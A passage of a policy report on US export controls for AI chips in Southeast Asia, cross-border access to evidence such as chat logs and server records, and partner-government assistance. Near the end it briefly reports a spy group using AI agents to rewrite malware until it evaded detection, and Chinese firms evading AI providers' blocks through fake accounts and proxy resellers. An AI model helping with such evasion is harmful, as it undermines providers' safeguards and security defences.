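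For police in a host state, the most important gap in the rules is that they don't cover crime by anyone else. If the eight chips used by the fraud gang in Jakarta were B200s, they would total 288,000 TPP, or 2.4 per cent of the threshold. If the gang were based in Kuala Lumpur, it could rent 10,000 chips without becoming a restricted company.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

The rule adds up the access that restricted companies have across "linked data centres", so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across several of its own linked sites. Sites are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one, and a digital connection is enough. Two sites with the same owner but no such connection would seem to count separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips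 that serve restricted companies apart from the rest.

A licence may also be necessary if a company outside the embargoed countries rents the chips and then trains a model for a restricted company, helps to train one, or supplies that company with a finished model. A cloud provider can't know that a customer in Bangkok will supply its model to a client in Shenzhen unless the customer tells it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

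### Later changes of use

Most export controls focus on the sale. Under section 744.24, if an operator starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, that change itself counts as a transfer and needs a licence, whether or not the chips move. The operator is responsible even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Suppliers that ship without a licence now have to tell the recipient about this duty, so an operator that buys new chips can't easily claim it didn't know. It also can't avoid the duty by having a foreign manufacturer put the chips into its own servers. US rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but companies can't use that exemption if they know the server will be used for a prohibited purpose.

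### When missing information counts as knowledge

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which would normally give suppliers a reason not to ask. The rule removes this incentive. A supplier must obtain details of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

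"Knowledge" in US export law already included being aware that something was highly probable. The new presumption goes further and makes it harder for an operator to buy chips if it has never asked its customers who owns them. The Bureau can also notify a company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular destination, which settles the question of knowledge.

This is probably the rule's most useful clause for a host state like Malaysia, because it gives data centres a commercial reason to learn who their customers are. But it works only when they want more chips, so an operator with a full building and no plans to expand has less to lose by keeping poor records.

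### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing power before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the operator must have the licence by the deadline, so a pending application is not enough.

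The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to read the term as more than 12 million TPP, to match the main clause. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

The Bureau's claim that its ban on remote access dates from 2023 also creates a problem with old contracts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the claim rests on the words "for an entity", which the Bureau now reads as covering a data centre where a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. On this reading, suppliers may have broken the law years ago without realising it. The Bureau says companies that broke the law should report themselves, while Katten advises them to talk to a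 lawyer first.

This claim about the past could make it harder for a host state to get customer records from operators. An operator that served mainly Chinese customers in 2024 may fear that its old customer list is evidence against it, and will be reluctant to give the list to its trade ministry if the ministry might pass it to Washington. A host government that wants those records may have to say in advance how it will use them.

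### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau says these countries have an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Commerce Department can add others. Shipments already on their way on 19 November don't need the new licence if they arrive within 30 days.

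This licence requirement depends on the chips' destination, so it applies even if the buyer has no foreign customers. A Malaysian hospital that wants chips to analyse scans needs a licence, and an operator in Johor may need one to sell its old H100s to a neighbouring company.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company can bring chips to Johor without a licence, while YTL would have to apply for one. But the American company, like any other, still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies from its Johor site.

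In exchange for the exemption, the supplier must report to the Bureau every month. According to The National Law Review, each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product name, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports don't include serial numbers, but they contain most of the other information a host state needs for its own chip inventory.

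When the Bureau reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country cooperates with it on enforcement. It also threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

### A Malaysian operator with two difficult customers

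Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s in Johor and rents them out. One tenant, registered in Singapore but with a parent company in Shenzhen, rents 500. A Malaysian reseller rents another 400 and has not said who its customers are. Local businesses with no foreign ties rent the rest.

The operator should look first at the tenant's ownership. The tenant is a restricted company because of its parent, even though it is registered in Singapore. Its 500 chips amount to 7,916,000 TPP, which is under the threshold. They are also only a quarter of the operator's computing power, so the tenant is not the "primary" user under the Bureau's reading of the 2023 rule. If the tenant had brought in its own H100s, they would have needed a licence, which has been required since 2023 for chips going to a company with a Chinese parent.

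The answer then depends on the reseller:

| Reseller's chips that serve restricted companies | Total with the tenant's 500 | TPP | Licence needed, if the Bureau adds customers together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| 200 | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| 258 | 758 | Just over 12 million | Yes |
| 400 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |

The last column has a condition because the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the TPP used by separate restricted customers. If each customer is counted separately, this operator can't reach the threshold, since even the reseller's 400 chips total only 6.3 million TPP. But the clause refers to access for "companies", in the plural, so adding them together is safer until the Bureau says otherwise.

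If the reseller refuses to name its customers, the operator hasn't necessarily broken the rule. But the next time the operator orders chips, the supplier will ask about its customers, and the operator won't be able to say who uses a fifth of its capacity. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt, get a licence on the assumption that the use is prohibited, or turn down the order. For the operator, the rent from 400 chips is probably not worth putting the new order at risk.

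The operator could offer the reseller a new contract that limits restricted companies to 200 chips, which would leave a margin of 57 chips. The contract would also require the reseller to name those companies and their owners. As Katten recommends, it should let the operator audit the reseller and suspend its service. If the reseller won't sign, the operator should stop serving it.

The operator should also check its old figures. If restricted companies were already using 900 of its chips before 19 November, it must get a licence by 17 February or reduce their share. Cutting 143 chips would bring their total to 757. The operator could do this in an afternoon if its contracts allow it, but nobody knows how long a licence will take.

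If the tenant later exchanged its 500 H100s for 500 B200s, its share would rise to 18 million TPP and exceed the threshold alone. The operator would also have to meet the five-country licence requirement to import the new chips into Malaysia, regardless of who would use them.

At no point in all this does the operator have to tell the Malaysian government anything.

### The Remote Access Security Act and Nvidia's sales condition

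The Bureau's power to make this rule is uncertain. The Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that it did, the court might strike down the clauses that treat a change of customer as a transfer of chips. The ordinary licence requirement for shipments to the five countries seems to have a clearer legal basis.

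Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025. He argued that controls on physical exports let China reach American technology "through the cloud", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill, but at last report the Senate had not. If the Senate hasn't passed it by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would give the Bureau clearer legal authority to control remote access, and might let it apply those controls to data centres in the United States too.

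Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia made the 49 per cent cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business a condition of sale in November 2026, shortly before the Bureau's rule. A private company can impose such a condition quickly and without a new law, but it can also drop it when sales fall.

The two limits catch different operators. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition, although those chips total about 78 million TPP, more than six times the US threshold. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to several Chinese companies would fail Nvidia's condition, even though the rented chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. A percentage limit therefore gives the most room to the largest operators, which are the ones that can support a serious training run. The government's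 fixed number is a better measure of what a customer could do.

### Whether the rule helps the host state

The Bureau describes the November rule's aim as preventing threats to US national security and foreign policy, so it is hard to call the rule assistance if that means helping another state protect its own people. A host state may share some of the Bureau's aim, but nobody has to ask it which customers it is worried about.

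The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what it does. A Cambodian university renting 800 H100s in Malaysia for rice research would trigger the licence requirement, but a Malaysian company using the same chips to run scams would not. The Bureau might well approve the university's licence after a review, but nothing in section 744.24 would bring the scam to anyone's attention.

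The Bureau will also receive monthly reports on chips going to American companies in the five countries, and licence applications for most other chips sent there, so it should soon know about nearly every lawful new shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia. The first monthly reports, covering late November, were due on 1 December 2026, the day Johari told parliament that Malaysia had no such information. The Bureau does not have to share any of these records with the host state.

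The United States doesn't seem to be making up for this with more help elsewhere. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that penalties for breaking export rules were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. A small operator in Johor with no export lawyer is more likely to make an honest mistake under those conditions.

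Defenders of the rule can point out that it works faster than anything the host state could do alone. Within a week, a chip supplier can hold back a shipment until a data centre names its customers. Some of the dangers the Bureau lists, such as cyber-espionage and disinformation, also threaten Southeast Asian governments, so making it harder for a hostile state to train models for these purposes could protect them as well.

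That second benefit is plausible but hard to measure, and it doesn't extend to much of the recorded misuse. The hackers in Changsha who took citizens' details from a Southeast Asian government agency used Claude, so the rule would not have affected them.

The first benefit is more substantial. The rule should leave Malaysian operators with customer records they didn't have before, and a host government with the right law can order operators to hand them over. The licence reviews also give Malaysia some bargaining power, because the Bureau considers a country's cooperation on enforcement. Malaysia could offer joint inspections and its own customs data in return for the import records. Washington varies its terms by country. Under a separate rule from July 2026, applications for the United Arab Emirates start with a presumption of approval, while those for Malaysia are reviewed case by case.

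The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A host government could submit one asking the Bureau to send each of the five countries a copy of the monthly reports on chips going there, and to tell the country when the Bureau refuses a licence because of a suspicious customer. Neither change would weaken the controls on China. If the Bureau declines, Malaysia can still require the companies that receive the chips to file the same details with its own trade ministry.

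## Investigating across borders

A company's warning or an odd customs entry can start an inquiry, but it is rarely enough to convict anyone. Prosecutors need the original records, a witness who can explain them to a court, and proof that investigators obtained them lawfully. If the records are abroad, investigators must either persuade another state to use its powers on their behalf or rely on a law that lets them order the foreign company to produce the records.

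Some records are harder for police to obtain than others. Subscriber information identifies the account holder through a name, phone number or payment card. Traffic data shows when someone used the account and from which network address. Content is what the user typed and what the model answered. Most legal systems protect content more strictly than the other two, so police investigating the dating scam against Indonesian men might learn who paid for an account long before they could read its prompts.

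| Route | In force in December 2026? | Usual time | Does it reach prompts and answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-to-police contact | Yes, no treaty needed | Hours to never | Rarely |
| Mutual legal assistance | Yes, between many states | 6 to 24 months | Yes, with a court order in the company's state |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Yes, for the United Kingdom and Australia | Depends on the order | Probably |
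| Budapest Convention's second protocol | No | 30 to 90 days, if it takes effect | Only in emergencies |
| EU e-evidence rules | Yes, since 18 August 2026 | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Yes |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | No | Not yet known | Not from US companies unless the United States joins |

### Police contact and mutual legal assistance

Asking a foreign police force for help may take only a phone call. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request, a senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times. They found server racks that seemed still to be packed, but no AI chips. Yet shipping records show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The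 mismatch is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the chips left Indonesia. Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta, and it is unclear whether officers searched every site.

A police force that receives such a request can use only the powers its own law gives it, and it can ignore the request. The information it passes on may guide an inquiry but not be in a form that a court will accept. Police can also ask an AI company directly. The company may volunteer subscriber information, but US law limits what message content communications companies may disclose to a foreign government.

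The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, makes police contact more dependable. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), and the United States is also a party. Each party must staff a contact point around the clock. Another party can ask it to have data preserved for at least 60 days, and if a formal request for the data arrives in that time, the data stays preserved until that request is decided. Investigators should ask for preservation on the first day, because a user or company may delete the records within weeks.

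The formal request is mutual legal assistance. For records held by an American AI company, it normally works like this:

1. A prosecutor describes the suspected crime, the account and the records needed, and explains how they are connected.
2. The prosecutor's justice ministry sends the request to the US Justice Department.
3. Lawyers there check it, and often send it back for more detail.
4. A US prosecutor asks a judge for an order or, for content, a search warrant.
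5. The company hands over the records, which return through the same offices.

A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that getting evidence from another country usually took six to 24 months. The wait sometimes discourages investigators from requesting it, according to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence Regulation*.

A request can also fail for legal reasons. A US judge will issue a search warrant only if there is probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime, a stricter test than police in some countries are used to. Many treaties let a state refuse if the conduct isn't a crime in both countries. Malaysian and Singaporean law may not punish a breach of American export rules, so American investigators may need to show that somebody also lied on a customs form.

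### Orders sent straight to the company

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets the US government sign agreements that allow a partner country's authorities to send orders directly to American companies. The United Kingdom's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. For example, a British judge can approve an order under British law. A British office then checks that the order meets the agreement's terms and sends it to the company, which replies without waiting for an American court.

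The agreements cover only serious crimes, and partners may not use them to target Americans or people in the United States. They remove the American legal barrier to disclosure, but any duty on a company to disclose data has to come from the partner's own law. The British agreement covers companies that let the public communicate or that store or process data for the public, which seems broad enough to include chatbot providers. The main obstacle for an assisted state is getting an agreement at all. The US attorney general must first certify that the state's laws protect privacy and civil liberties well enough, and many of the states least able to detect misuse would probably fail that test.

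The European Union's approach instead depends on access to its market. Since 18 August 2026, a company that offers covered online services in the EU has had to appoint a representative or office there to receive orders, even if all its servers are elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), the rules cover non-European companies with an office in the EU, with many users there, or with services aimed at people there. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the covered services, so the orders can cover chat records.

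A Portuguese prosecutor investigating a fraud could get a judge's approval and send a production order to an AI company's representative in Dublin. The company would normally have 10 days to hand over the prompts and answers, or eight hours if a life were in danger. Orders for content are generally limited to offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The prosecutor could also order the company to preserve data for 60 days, extendable to 90, according to Clifford Chance (2026). Loksa's *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* explains that a company risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't comply.

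European authorities had begun sending orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), although some member states were still passing the necessary national laws. Denmark is not taking part. A company can object that another country's law forbids the disclosure, so American privacy law may still delay some orders to American companies.

States outside the EU can't use these rules. They could require AI companies to appoint a local representative, but a company might leave a small market rather than comply. Companies would be less likely to leave if the members of a regional group, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), adopted the requirement together.

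### The two treaties that have not taken effect

The second protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators in one member state ask a company in another directly for subscriber information. If the company did not answer within 30 days, they could ask its government to enforce the order. That government should try to deliver the order within 45 days, and the company would then have 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 days to produce traffic data. Going through the government would therefore take up to about 65 days for subscriber information and 90 days for traffic data.

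The protocol covers content only in emergencies. It would help police find out who was behind an account, but they would usually still need mutual legal assistance to read the conversations. Costa Rica and Hungary will also require foreign investigators to notify prosecutors in those countries whenever they send an order to a company there, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

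According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, 52 states, including the United States, have signed the protocol, but only four have ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, which could happen soon. But it would bind only the states that ratify it, so it would be of little use for reaching OpenAI or Anthropic until the United States does.

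The UN Cybercrime Convention is much further from taking effect. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, partly to help states share electronic evidence of serious crimes. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications the convention needs. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Malaysia has signed it, but the United States has not.

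Russia first pushed for the convention, and its early proposals alarmed civil rights groups and technology companies. An AI company would have reason to be cautious if a government used the convention to request a journalist's chats.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Megaspeed inquiry shows how little these routes help when two governments don't tell each other what they are doing. Megaspeed grew out of a Singapore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, set up in 2023. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation described in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

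The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip smuggling. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The Commerce and Justice departments gave this account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises.

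Singapore's police and customs service had started an inquiry in February 2025 without a request from any other country. They were investigating Megaspeed and several other companies that had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore.

On 24 June 2025, officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it first learned of American interest in her or the company through this visit. The US statement says that Singaporean officers took part. Both accounts could be true if the Americans told Singapore only when they arranged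 the visit. Even so, the two governments had been investigating the same company for about four months before Singapore learned of the US inquiry.

The Americans had at least some reason to know that Singapore was interested in such shipments. On 3 March 2025 K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for law and home affairs, had publicly asked the United States and Malaysia for information about servers that Dell and Super Micro had supplied to companies in Singapore. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

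Singaporean police also interviewed Huang on 24 June. They took her passport because she did not live in Singapore and might not have returned for further questioning. On 7 July the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked US officials to help get Super Micro to cooperate. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

Singaporean authorities wanted to know what Super Micro had told US authorities about the servers that Megaspeed allegedly ordered, and whether it had registered them as going to Malaysia, a source told CBS News in *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help*. Those records could have shown whether the declarations in Singapore were false, but Singapore says it received little help.

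In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February, eight months after taking it, and she left Singapore the same day. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

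Eight months is near the fast end of the usual range for mutual legal assistance. It is unclear whether Singapore ever made a formal request, but if it had made one in July 2025, the answer could easily have arrived after Huang left. A state that holds someone's passport while waiting for foreign evidence needs that evidence much sooner than the normal procedure provides it.

Neither US department has explained why it gave so little help. One possible reason is that American prosecutors were preparing a case of their own. On 16 March 2026, less than three weeks after Huang left Singapore, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder and two other men. It may have feared that sharing the company's records would alert suspects. That would justify some secrecy, but US officials could still have told Singapore that they had a conflicting inquiry and when they expected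 they could help.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it ran a "legitimate and lawful business", according to Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026). Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The US statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, and no authority has publicly found that it broke the rules.

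Super Micro also disputes Singapore's account. It says it has engaged with every request from the Singaporean authorities and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. The claim about Megaspeed could be consistent with Singapore's suspicions if another company bought the servers and passed them on. The serial numbers in Super Micro's sales records could help establish whether that happened.

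Accounts differ on where the hardware went. The Indonesian official said most of it probably went through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. Singaporean investigators suspect that some or all of the servers went from Malaysia to China. The New York Times reported that chips stayed in Malaysia and that Chinese customers rented them. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that chips linked to the case had left the country. Different batches may have taken different routes, but no government has publicly matched the sellers' serial numbers with the customs records of all three Southeast Asian countries.

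The case received much more attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of passing information to Beijing. China calls the suspicion groundless. Singapore was not investigating her for spying.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, discussed the case with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. The two governments agreed to keep talking but announced no next steps, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Singapore had returned the passport almost nine months earlier.

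### How companies can deceive inspectors

The US visit to Megaspeed was a post-shipment verification, which checks whether exported goods have reached the declared buyer and place. The Bureau of Industry and Security chooses a shipment and arranges the visit with the host government. Its officers then compare the equipment with the shipping papers and ask how the buyer uses it. Under a 2022 policy, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, the Bureau can put the company on a list that makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, it can put the company on its main trade blacklist.

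In Megaspeed's case, the servers that interested Singapore's police had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, so officers could not count them during the visit. They could examine records and question Huang, but they would have had to go to Malaysia to see whether the servers were still there.

Inspectors in the right country may still be counting dummy servers, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors accuse the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others of conspiring from around October 2023 to send about $2.5 billion of servers to China without licences. The servers contained Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. The men allegedly used forged documents and ordered the servers through a Southeast Asian front company.

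Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea makes the basic allegations about the scheme more credible but doesn't prove the case against Liaw. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including two Super Micro employees, over an order for 130 servers with B300 chips. The buyer was supposed to use the servers at a site in Taiwan. More than half allegedly went to customers in China, some directly and others through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong.

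A buyer who knows when inspectors are coming has time to set up fake servers. A joint inspection team could give the buyer as little notice as the law allows, while customs officers in the host country check records of recent outgoing freight. If the real servers have already left the country, those records might show it even when the fakes are convincing.

Such an inspection still wouldn't show who is using the servers. Inspectors looking for remote access have to ask for customer accounts and network records as well as serial numbers.

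### Singapore's server-fraud cases

Singapore's prosecutors have brought some server cases to court without enforcing American export controls, by accusing people of deceiving the companies that sold them the servers. A supplier may agree to a sale only if the buyer promises not to pass the equipment on, and lying about that can be fraud under Singaporean law, whatever US export rules require.

An anonymous tip led Singaporean police to search 22 locations on 26 February 2025. The next day prosecutors charged two Singaporean men with conspiring to defraud a server supplier by falsely promising that the goods would go only to authorised users. They also charged a Chinese man with falsely naming a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. The case involves servers worth more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly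 Involving Nvidia Chips*. CBS News reports that Singapore had charged five people in the wider case by mid-November 2026. A source told the network that the case is separate from the Megaspeed inquiry, although both began in the same month.

Malaysia could consider the same approach to cases like Speedmatrix, where Johari couldn't see which law might apply. If a Malaysian company had lied to a supplier about who would use the chips, the police could investigate whether it had committed ordinary fraud.

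Fraud cases depend heavily on evidence from the supposed victim, the supplier, which has to document what the buyer promised. Prosecutors then have to show where the goods actually went. A supplier under investigation in another country may be reluctant to cooperate, because documents that prove the buyer lied could also show that the supplier's own staff ignored warning signs.

### British Columbia and OpenAI's records

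British Columbia's attempts to obtain OpenAI's records on the Tumbler Ridge attacker show that chat logs can be as hard to get as server records. In February 2026, soon after the attack, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information on its policies and practices and on its models' exchanges with the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar. The commissioner was investigating how OpenAI used personal information, including whether ChatGPT's answers might have influenced Van Rootselaar's behaviour.

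OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened a formal investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). By the end of October, more than eight months after the first request, the commissioner was still waiting.

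OpenAI also refused the provincial government's request for the chat history. Yet *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company wanted the families' lawsuits moved to British Columbia partly because evidence would be easier to compel there. That argument may be fair for local witnesses and police files, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's own records, given that the company challenged the commissioner's order.

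The California courts moved faster. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered the conversations in the lawsuits against OpenAI to be made public, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed limited redactions for matters such as advice on making explosives, but OpenAI had wanted to keep all the conversations secret. The order came less than eleven weeks after the province sued, though the families had sued earlier. The plaintiffs had probably already seen the conversations, because they had proposed the redactions.

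OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, the US law that limits what communications companies may disclose about their users' messages. The judge found that the company had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT, which is narrower than ruling that it doesn't apply. If other courts go further and decide that the law doesn't cover chatbots, AI companies will lose an important reason for refusing requests from foreign governments. Their users will also lose some protection, including people whose governments want to read their political conversations.

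US courts have given private parties access to far more data. On 5 January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT logs to the news organisations suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The logs are anonymised, so they raise fewer privacy concerns than one person's full history. Still, a foreign regulator may find US courts more useful than its own powers.

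A small state may be able to get documents without suing. US law allows a federal court to order a person or company in its district to produce them for use in a foreign legal proceeding. Lawyers cost money and the judge can refuse, but the state could try this in a serious case.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police can seek evidence for its criminal investigation through mutual legal assistance, but a privacy commissioner or a government preparing a civil claim generally can't. The court's release of the conversations won't fully meet the commissioner's request, which also covers OpenAI's internal policies.

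### What to agree on before a case begins

An assisted state and a supplier state can settle some of these problems in a short written agreement. The agreement could make sure that requests reach the right people and get an answer, though the states would still need treaties and courts for compulsory orders.

Each side should name one contact in its police force and one in its prosecution service, with someone available at all hours for emergencies. It should also name a contact for regulators, who might otherwise have nobody to call. For chip cases, the supplier state's contact must be able to reach both the export control agency and the criminal prosecutors. Singapore, for example, had dealt with Commerce Department officers in person but sent its later requests to the Justice Department and the FBI.

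The deadlines should depend on what the requesting state needs. The partner could confirm a request within two working days, provide subscriber information or shipping records within 30 days, and answer within hours if a life is at risk. If police are holding a suspect's passport, the request should give the date they must return it, and the partner should say before then whether it will help. Even a refusal lets investigators look elsewhere while the suspect is still in the country.

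A preservation request should take effect on the day the contact receives it, before any argument over disclosure. The agreement should list chat records, account details, cloud billing records, server orders, serial numbers and shipping papers, since a promise to preserve "communications" might not cover a server maker's sales files. The company should not tell the customer about a request while it is pending unless the law requires it.

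The duty to disclose a parallel inquiry is the hardest part to negotiate, because a leak could ruin an undercover operation. Without exchanging evidence, the two sides could compare encrypted lists of the companies they are investigating, using the same technique that lets cloud providers find customers they have in common. If a name appeared on both lists, the contacts would have to speak within a week. Either side could delay that conversation if it thought the other might warn the suspect, but a senior official should have to approve the delay and review it every 90 days.

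Such a system would probably have revealed the overlap over Megaspeed in early 2025, several months before the June visit. Singapore would then have had time to ask for Super Micro's records before taking Huang's passport.

A host state has some leverage to secure this duty because American officers need its cooperation to inspect sites on its territory. It could promise quick access for post-shipment checks in return for learning what each check is about and receiving the results. That would serve it better than refusing inspections, which could put local companies on a US blacklist.

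## Warnings, training and tools from partner governments

One government can help another before there is a suspect or a criminal case. It can pass on what its agencies know about a threat, lend staff who have handled similar cases, or hand over draft laws and software. This help can arrive faster than evidence obtained through a court because no judge has to approve it, but the donor decides what to send and when.

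| Help | What it contains | What the recipient needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat advisory | A description of a group or a method, often public | Someone to work out whether it applies locally |
| Technical indicators | Network addresses, web domains, digital fingerprints of malicious files | Network records, and staff to search them |
| Test results | How often a model helps with harmful requests, and in which languages | A contact at the developer who can fix the fault |
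| Seconded staff | A foreign specialist who works inside the agency for some months | Real cases, and permission to let a foreigner see them |
| Training | Courses for police, customs officers or analysts | Staff who stay in the job |
| Software | Programs for receiving reports, sharing indicators or handling licences | Money for upkeep, and rules on who may search |
| Model law | A draft for parliament to adapt | Lawyers who can fit it to existing law |

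Technical indicators are probably the cheapest of these to use. MISP, a free program maintained by a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lets agencies exchange indicators automatically and compare them with their own records. But indicators can go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group behind the North African break-in used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious programs, and to rewrite any that were recognised until they no longer triggered detection. A list of file fingerprints may be useless against such a group if it takes a month to pass between two foreign ministries.

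Descriptions of methods stay useful for longer. The same group broke into companies that run hotel wifi and redirected guests to its own servers. A national agency can warn hotels about this method even after the group has changed its programs.

An agency loses the benefit of training as trained staff leave. If it trains ten analysts once and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, about three will be left after four years. A donor that paid to train two or three new analysts every year would keep the team at roughly ten.

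### The US notice on six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

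In April the White House accused China of large-scale campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department also sent a cable asking its staff around the world to raise distillation with their foreign counterparts, TechRadar reports.

The September advisory was far more detailed. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company targeted and described how the companies disguised their requests. They used fraudulent accounts, shared single accounts across many network addresses, and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests to an American model and hide where they came from. If an AI company blocked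 one route, the operators switched to another automatically.

A third country would first need to look for these middlemen on its own territory. Police could search for businesses that advertise cheap access to American models, then check who owns and pays them. The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This label means anyone may share the information, so a government could send it straight to local cloud companies and banks.

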